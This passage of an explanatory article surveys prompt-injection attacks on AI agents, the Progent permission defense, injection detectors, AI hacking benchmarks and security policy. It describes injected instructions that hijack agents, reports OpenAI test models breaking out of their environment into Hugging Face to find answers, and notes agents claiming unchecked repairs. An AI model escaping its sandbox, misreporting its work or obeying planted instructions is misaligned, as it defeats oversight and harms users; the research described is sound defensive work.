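| AgentDojo | o3-mini | 38% | 63% | 71% |
| VWA-adv | GPT-4o | 36% | 54% | 70% |

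Attack success nearly doubled, but much of the gain came from the starting collection, which accounts for 25 of the 33 percentage points on AgentDojo. The five best injections also succeeded on tasks that the search had not used, in 65% of cases on AgentDojo and 59% on VWA-adv, compared with 34% and 44% for the benchmarks' own attacks.

The injections transferred unevenly to other models. On new AgentDojo tasks, they succeeded 4% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19% against GPT-4o, compared with 8% and 25% for the benchmark's own attacks. An attack tuned to one model can evidently work less well against another model than a simple attack does.

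Wang and colleagues also tested the review attack on a local copy of a shopping site. They posted the injection from a regular customer account, and the agent opened whatever address they chose.

### How Progent limits an agent

Even if a model can't reliably recognize planted instructions, a developer can limit what happens when it follows one. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) does this by checking every tool call, the agent's request to run a tool with specific details, such as an email's recipient and text. The researchers chose tool calls because an agent can't affect the outside world without them. Berkeley researchers led the work with colleagues in Santa Barbara and Singapore, and Song is the last author.

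Companies, developers and users can write permanent rules that apply to every task. A language model writes the other rules for each task, using only the user's request and the list of available tools. It hasn't seen any outside material at that point, so instructions planted in that material can't influence it.

Take a user who asks an assistant to tell everyone in an email thread that Friday's meeting has moved. The first rules allow the assistant to read that thread and nothing else. The thread turns out to include two other people, Ana and Ben, so the model proposes a new rule:

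> Allow "send email" only if every recipient is Ana or Ben.

This gives the assistant a new power, so the user has to approve the change, and does. Suppose one message in the thread contains a hidden instruction to forward everything to an outside address, and the assistant tries to obey. Progent checks the call against the rules and blocks it because the recipient is neither Ana nor Ben. It then returns an error message with a reminder of the original task, and the assistant can still email Ana and Ben.

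The check is ordinary code. It first applies the rules that forbid calls, then those that allow them, and blocks any call that no rule allows. The same call under the same rules always gets the same result, however persuasive the hidden instruction was. The rules are also stored outside the model's text, so they can't disappear the way Yue's instruction did.

An agent learns things as it works, so the model can propose changes to the rules along the way. By then it may have read hostile text, and Progent therefore checks the changes too. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that the current rules P allow. New rules P′ take effect automatically only if

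> A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Progent applies a change without approval only if the old rules already allowed everything the new ones allow. To check this, an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, searches for a call that the new rules allow and the old ones do not. If the model proposes removing Ben from the list, no such call exists and the change goes through. If it proposes adding the outside address, an email to that address is such a call, so Progent requires approval.

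Shi and colleagues call this guarantee "monotonic confinement," meaning that the agent's permissions can't expand without approval. It doesn't ensure that the original rules were right, and hostile text could in principle cause the model to shrink the permissions so far that the agent can't finish its task.

### Effect on attacks and useful work

With agents running on GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, a benchmark with ten kinds of agents, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as they did without Progent. A cruder defense, which removes whole tools regardless of the details of each call, blocked more useful work and let more attacks through.

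In the main tests, every expansion of the rules was approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver's check therefore could not block any expansion, and the low attack success rates came from the model writing sensible rules and the code enforcing them. With only the initial rules and no updates, the attack success rate on AgentDojo was 2.5%. When a security-conscious person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, the rate was zero.

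Only 6% of updates on AgentDojo needed approval, so a careful user would have had few decisions to make. But the researchers had already given the agents permanent permission to use harmless read-only tools, which probably reduced the number of requests.

Progent's developers also tested it against three attacks designed to get past it, one of which used AgentVigil, and success rates rose only slightly. This is encouraging, but people testing their own defense may miss attacks that a determined outsider would find.

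### Where the rules fall short

A rule can work exactly as written and still be too loose to stop an attack. For example, a rule that allows emails to anyone in a thread also allows emails to an attacker who has written to that thread. Kim and colleagues describe a real case in AutoGPT, a popular open-source agent. It checked commands against a list of permitted ones but looked only at the first word, so a forbidden command could follow a permitted one on the same line.

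Rules written by a model can be wrong in less obvious ways. Most of Progent's failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues think a person would struggle to tell them apart without knowing in advance which tools to trust. When they used that knowledge to write rules by hand, the attack success rate fell to zero.

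*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises a related objection, that hostile text in a tool's output may lead Progent to loosen its own rules. The solver keeps Progent from doing this silently, but someone still has to refuse the request to loosen them. Kim and colleagues warn that frequent approval prompts wear users down and that many people don't know enough about security to judge the prompts.

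The hardest attacks to stop use only permitted actions. A rule that lets an assistant email only Ana and Ben doesn't limit what the email says, so an injected instruction could make the assistant send them the wrong time or include confidential information. An attacker might also persuade a travel agent to book one legitimate hotel over another. Shi and colleagues put such attacks outside Progent's scope and removed two of them from their AgentDojo tests, arguing that a person reading the same false information couldn't spot the problem either.

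Progent also can't stop attacks that only change what the agent tells its user. For example, a planted review could make the agent praise a bad product in its summary to a shopper, and Progent wouldn't block this because the agent makes no forbidden tool call.

### Detecting injections

The more common approach is to screen incoming text and block anything that looks like an injection. This could in theory catch the misleading review, which Progent would miss. But the detector, usually a language model itself, has to infer the intent behind a text. It will block ordinary emails that contain requests if it is too strict, and miss injections worded as routine instructions if it is too lenient.

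Song has also worked on detecting prompt injections. In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) trained a detector by repeatedly altering injections to escape detection and adjusting the detector to catch them. They reported that it detected both existing attacks and ones adapted to evade it.

Later tests of DataSentinel were much less favorable. Shi, Song and colleagues found that it and two other detectors were ineffective on AgentDojo, where they missed attacks and raised false alarms. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found 12 defenses, including DataSentinel, weak against attackers who adapt to the defense.

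Detectors can still stop unsophisticated attacks, and a developer can use one alongside Progent, which can block a forbidden tool call without recognizing the attack.

### Injection in late 2026

Research from outside Song's group suggests that injection is still far from solved. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a November review of 98 sources, collected 660 pairings of an attack with a safeguard that might counter it. Researchers had directly assessed only 278 of these, and the safeguard gave strong coverage in 32. It is unclear whether the safeguards work in the other 382. The review found significant gaps for attacks that take effect after a delay or combine several steps.

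Web agents pose an additional problem because they look at pages as well as read text. According to *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026), researchers have done little to test these agents' defenses against attackers who adapt. The benchmark lets an attacker query a defended agent for up to ten rounds and revise a malicious pop-up or page after each one.

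Xu and colleagues cite security analyses suggesting that prompt injection may be a permanent weakness of systems built on language models. If so, developers should assume that some injections will succeed, and should limit the damage they can do. Progent is based on the same reasoning, though Kim and colleagues concede that practical, general-purpose defenses "remain largely elusive".

The problem extends to agents used for security work. In July 2026, AI Now Institute's *Double Agents* presented a proof-of-concept attack on popular agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. When someone used one of these agents to defend against cyberattacks, an attacker could use it to run code on that person's machine.

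## AI agents as attackers and Song's case for security-based policy

Attackers can hijack someone else's agent, but they can also use their own agents to break into other people's software. Since 2025, Song and colleagues at Berkeley and elsewhere have built a series of benchmarks that measure how well agents do this.

Hacking ability covers at least four skills: reproducing a flaw that someone has already described, finding one that nobody has reported, exploiting one to gain something such as control of the victim's machine, and repairing one. These skills don't always improve together. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had become better at finding flaws but was still far behind another of its models, Mythos 5, at exploiting them.

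### Reproducing and finding flaws

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether agents can reproduce known flaws. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR, with Zhun Wang, who also led AgentVigil, as first author and Song as last. The benchmark contains 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects. The agent receives a short description of a flaw and the project's code from before the repair, and has to write a proof of concept, an input that triggers the flaw. It succeeds if the input triggers the flaw in the old version but not in the repaired one.

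When the paper came out in June 2025, the best agents succeeded about 20% of the time. In the talk *Frontier AI in Cybersecurity* that November, Song (2025) reported rates of around 18% for Claude Sonnet 4 and around 28% for its successor, Sonnet 4.5. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, lists 51% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 83.1% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic tested in April 2026. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work, reached 85.6%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. The early results come from a sample of 300 flaws and the Mythos Preview result from all 1,507, so they are not strictly comparable, but the difference in samples can't explain a fourfold rise.

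Most of these scores are based on one attempt per flaw, so they understate what a patient attacker could do. Song said that Sonnet 4.5's score rose from about 28% to about 67% when Anthropic gave it 30 attempts at each flaw. If every attempt at every flaw had an independent 28% chance of success, the model would have reproduced nearly all of them. About a third were evidently too hard for it even with repeated attempts. That limit matters much less to an attacker who can use any flaw that works than to someone who needs to check a particular one.

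The researchers also used agents to look for unreported flaws and found 34, along with 18 incomplete past repairs. Automated tools had long been testing these programs. Song said the agents often cost only a few dollars to run. She also described BountyBench, a smaller benchmark of 40 real flaws, mostly in web applications, for which companies had paid rewards.

### Turning a flaw into an attack

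A proof of concept may only crash a program, but an attacker usually wants to run code on the victim's machine, which takes much more work. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 898 past flaws, each with an input that triggers it, and tested whether the agents could turn the flaws into working exploits. Of the flaws, 520 were in ordinary programs, 185 in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Berkeley led the project with three other academic institutions. Researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are among the co-authors, but the academics designed the benchmark.

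Each test machine contains a secret string, called a flag, that the agent can read only by running code with privileges it isn't supposed to have. To succeed, the agent must get the flag by exploiting the flaw it was given, not some other, easier one. Another AI model reads the record of the attempt and judges whether the agent did so.

The main test allowed two hours per flaw, with the developers' safety filters off and the target's usual defenses disabled. One such defense randomizes where a program keeps its data in memory, so that an attacker can't predict the location. The researchers then turned the target's defenses on and repeated the attempts that had succeeded.

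| Model | Flags captured | Exploits of the given flaw | Exploits with defenses on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |

Mythos Preview exploited 17% of the flaws and GPT-5.5 13%. Standard defenses stopped most of these exploits, so decades-old security techniques still work against AI attackers, though not completely. The gap between the first two columns also shows that agents could exploit flaws other than the one they were given, as GPT-5.5 did to capture 90 flags. Agents usually came across a more useful flaw nearby, but in a few cases they decided the given flaw was a dead end and searched for another.

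The table's results for the top two models are not exactly comparable. Mythos Preview had some extra instructions, and only an Anthropic model judged its exploits, while two models from different companies judged GPT-5.5's. When the researchers checked both judges against human experts on 58 attempts, the Anthropic model made two mistakes, each time accepting an exploit of an unrelated flaw. Mythos Preview's result of 157 may therefore be slightly too high.

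A two-hour limit, however, holds the best models back. When Wang and colleagues announced the benchmark, they reported that in a separate run with six hours per flaw, Mythos Preview went from 127 exploits at two hours to 204 at the end and was still improving. Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes. Nobody knows the highest possible score, because some of the 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit.

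Newer models have since scored much higher. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 42.4% for the model of that name, compared with 30.4% for a version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards. OpenAI tested its own models without a time limit, although it said this made little difference. The fairest comparison is probably with Mythos Preview's six-hour result, which works out to about 23%, so the best score nearly doubled in four months. A model might have seen some of these old flaws in its training data, but GPT-6 Astra still succeeded 39% of the time on 20 serious V8 flaws from the previous three months.

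### Repairing a flaw

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on the defender's work from start to finish, using 920 past flaws in 139 projects. Tianneng Shi also led Progent, and Song is again the last author. In the easier version, the agent receives an input that triggers the flaw, along with the resulting crash report, and only has to write the repair. In the full version, it receives only the code, typically more than 600,000 lines, and has to find a flaw, prove it with a crash, and repair it without breaking the project's own tests. Each attempt has a limit of 90 minutes and $10.

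| Model | Repaired a flaw it was shown | Did the whole job, any flaw | Did the whole job, intended flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no spending limit | 85.8% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

Finding a flaw is harder than repairing it. GPT-5.4 found and triggered a flaw in 67.9% of tasks, and completed the repair in almost all of those. The spending limit also affects the results, as the two rows for Opus 4.6 show. The last column is much lower because large projects contain many flaws and the agent often repaired a different one. Those repairs are still useful, but a company that relied on one pass of an agent to remove a particular unknown flaw would usually not get it removed.

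In some repairs, the agent added a check where the program crashed but left the underlying mistake in place. The benchmark counted these repairs as successes if the tests passed. Agents also sometimes claimed to have repaired a flaw without checking. Shi and colleagues recommend that people review the repairs before using them. The benchmark covers only memory errors in C and C++ programs, so its scores may not apply to other common problems, such as a website that shows one customer another's data.

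### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing some of its models on ExploitGym when they left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers. The Berkeley team did not run the test.

According to The Star's *Creator of test that OpenAI models tried to cheat sounds alarm*, Jingxuan He, a Berkeley co-author of the benchmark, said models had cheated on it before, but only inside the test environment. The team had expected shortcuts and built in a way to detect them. He said that tests must now account for models going beyond the intended route, and that the software used to run the tests must be more secure.

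OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated the unreleased model involved and was working with two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, on an assessment. It later built a test that gives models a difficult or impossible task and records whether they go beyond the permitted target. On this test, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

The incident also complicates the case for measuring dangerous abilities, because the testing can itself be a source of risk. To find out how well a model can hack, a developer has to turn off the safeguards that would make it refuse, as OpenAI had done here.

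### Whether attackers gain first

Song begins her policy argument with the point that attackers adopt new technology early. She expects cybersecurity to be one of the biggest areas of AI risk because people already have many motives to attack, and AI makes attacks cheaper and easier to repeat on a large scale.

However, attackers can only use the tools they can get. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on ExploitGym, and in 88% of cases the filters stopped it before it took any action. Attackers could instead use models that anyone can download and modify, but these were much weaker in May. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.AI, exploited only four flaws. Restrictions therefore give defenders more time, but nobody can be sure how much, because downloadable models keep improving.

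Restrictions can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face tried to use an Anthropic model to deal with the July break-in, the model's safeguards interfered, and the company switched to a downloadable model from Z.AI. Jingxuan He later argued that such models should remain available.

The damage from a successful attack also grows as people hand more work to software and AI agents. A 2026 report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, notes that societies depend far more on digital infrastructure than they used to. But more hacking would lead to a catastrophe only after several further steps. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne told Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, that people wrongly assume an AI able to hack everything could control everything. This is a good objection to predictions that AI will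 take over the internet, but a weaker one to Song's claim, which would be true if AI merely led to many more ordinary break-ins at hospitals and banks.

Song's most contested claim is that AI will help attackers more than defenders in the near term. Both sides can use the same tool to find flaws, but an attacker needs only one that works, while a defender has to deal with all of them. If a company's software has 20 flaws and the company has a 95% chance of repairing each in time, there is a 64% chance that at least one remains. Repairs also spread slowly, and Song cited an estimate that hospitals take an average of 471 days to install them. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025), a survey by Song's group, compares the two sides at each stage of an attack and considers their costs.

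The high repair scores are evidence that AI agents could favor defenders. GPT-5.4 repaired 87% of the flaws it was shown on CyberGym-E2E but exploited only 6% of those on ExploitGym. The benchmarks use different flaws, and some of ExploitGym's may be unexploitable, but the gap is still large enough to matter. The ExploitGym results also weaken the idea that an attacker needs only one flaw, because an attacker facing several layers of defense often needs a way past each. However, a repair protects nobody until someone installs it. Even if an agent writes a repair in an hour, a hospital may take more than a year to apply it, and an attacker can study the published repair in the meantime.

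*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) offers the best real-world evidence that AI helps defenders. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of large US technology companies early access to Mythos Preview under a program called Project Glasswing. Mosk compared the flaws they disclosed with those from Chinese and Russian companies without access. The US companies more than doubled their disclosures relative to the others and still repaired flaws as quickly as before. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds.

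The drop in the share is less impressive than it sounds, because companies disclosed more flaws while the number exploited stayed the same. But the result is evidence against the fear that every extra disclosure gives attackers another opening. It comes from some of the world's best-resourced software companies, at a time when most attackers didn't have the same model. It shows that defenders can use a head start well, but provides little evidence about what happens once attackers catch up or about organizations that install patches late.

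Other security experts think familiar measures can largely control the threat. Matt Hartman, a former official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, told Johnson that companies can monitor agents, limit their permissions and detect unusual behavior, though this sacrifices some speed and capability. Song would probably agree, since Progent limits agents' permissions in this way. The disagreement is about whether organizations will adopt these measures in time, and Song's hospital figure is a reason for doubt. The National Academies take a position in between, concluding that AI will raise the risks in the near term but can strengthen security in the long run with enough investment and coordination. Galvin (2026) summarizes their call for better software, faster responses and more sharing of threat information.

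### Policy based on measured risk

Song wants policy to rest on measurements of what AI systems can do and what harm they cause. In 2024, Song and other academics published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They called for research into how much risk AI adds beyond what people could already do without it, more transparency from developers, and ways to detect harm early. They also proposed that governments agree in advance on how to respond if tests reveal a certain ability or harm. In a 2025 *Science* article, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani, Song and colleagues added that policy should help produce evidence faster as well as respond to it. Song returned to the subject in a February 2026 CyberWire podcast, *When AI Becomes the Hacker and the Defender*.

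The benchmarks are part of this program. Berkeley RDI publishes new models' scores on CyberGym, ExploitGym and CyberGym-E2E through its Frontier AI Cybersecurity Observatory, according to the center's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026). Song co-founded Virtue AI, which gave her a stake in the demand for such measurements, but publishing the scores at least lets others check them.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high standard of evidence can cause governments to neglect some risks. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, and AI companies control much of the information that regulators would need. Casper and his coauthors want governments to start with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to document and report risks.

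This is closer to Song's position than the title suggests, especially since the *Science* article also calls for policies that generate evidence. The harder disagreement is over what to do before that evidence is available. The best CyberGym score rose from about 20% to 83% in ten months. A legislature that started drafting a law after the first score could easily have finished after the abilities it was worried about had become common. Agreeing on responses in advance would help, but only if someone chooses the thresholds while the evidence is still thin, when a strict standard of evidence would require waiting. It also works best for risks that a benchmark can measure, and no benchmark like CyberGym exists for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of yet.

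When they announced ExploitGym in May 2026, Wang and colleagues warned that time for proactive governance was running out. They recommended adopting safety filters and controlled access to the strongest models without waiting for proof of widespread damage, while testing continued.

### Software that comes with a proof

Song thinks that finding and repairing flaws one by one will never be enough, and that the most effective defense is writing software that is secure from the start. The main tool for this is formal verification, a mathematical proof, checked by computer, that a program meets its specification. Unlike a test, which checks only particular inputs, a proof covers every input the specification allows. If the proof rules out a kind of memory error, an attacker can't find one by searching longer or using a better model. Jingxuan He likewise called for "formal guarantees" after the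 July break-in.

Proofs have always taken a lot of work, so people have mostly reserved them for small, critical programs. AI could change this by writing the proofs. Song's project with Schmidt Sciences aims to build tools that produce code together with its security specification and a proof. A computer checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it.

Verina, a benchmark that Song and colleagues built in 2025, tests how well models write short programs, specifications and proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The best model at first completed only 3.6% of the proofs, but the top score has since reached 96.8%. However, the programs are far smaller than the projects in CyberGym-E2E, and most of the software that attackers target today was not written with proofs in mind.

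A proof also shows only that a program meets its specification, which may be incomplete. For example, a careless specification for a program meant to return the largest number in a list might require only that the result be at least as large as every number in the list. A program that returns 1,000 for the list 3, 8, 5 meets this requirement, and a computer would accept the proof. The specification also has to require that the result be in the list.

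That mistake is easy to spot, but a specification for a browser or a hospital's records system has to describe every important thing an attacker must not be able to do. A model that writes both the specification and the proof can make the same oversight in both. The problem is worse for AI agents, because nobody knows how to write down mathematically what a user meant by a request. A proof about an agent would therefore have the same limit as Progent's rules, which can't ensure that a permitted email is accurate.
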